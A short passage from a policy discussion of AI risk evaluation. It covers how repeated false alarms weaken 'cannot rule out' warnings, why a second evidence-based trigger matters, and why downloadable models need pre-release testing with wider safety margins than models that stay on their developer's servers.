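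Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore warnings. When a company says that it "cannot rule out" a danger for model after model, readers can no longer tell from the phrase whether a model is slightly or very worrying. The company then needs a second trigger based on separate evidence, and must avoid redefining that trigger as models get close to it.

Early triggers suit models that run only on their developer's computers. If a later trial reveals more danger than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards within days, and if the alarm was false, it can loosen them. METR's proposal for twice-yearly trials depends on developers being able to make these changes. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't add safeguards to the copies, so the tests have to come before release and the margin for error has to be much larger.
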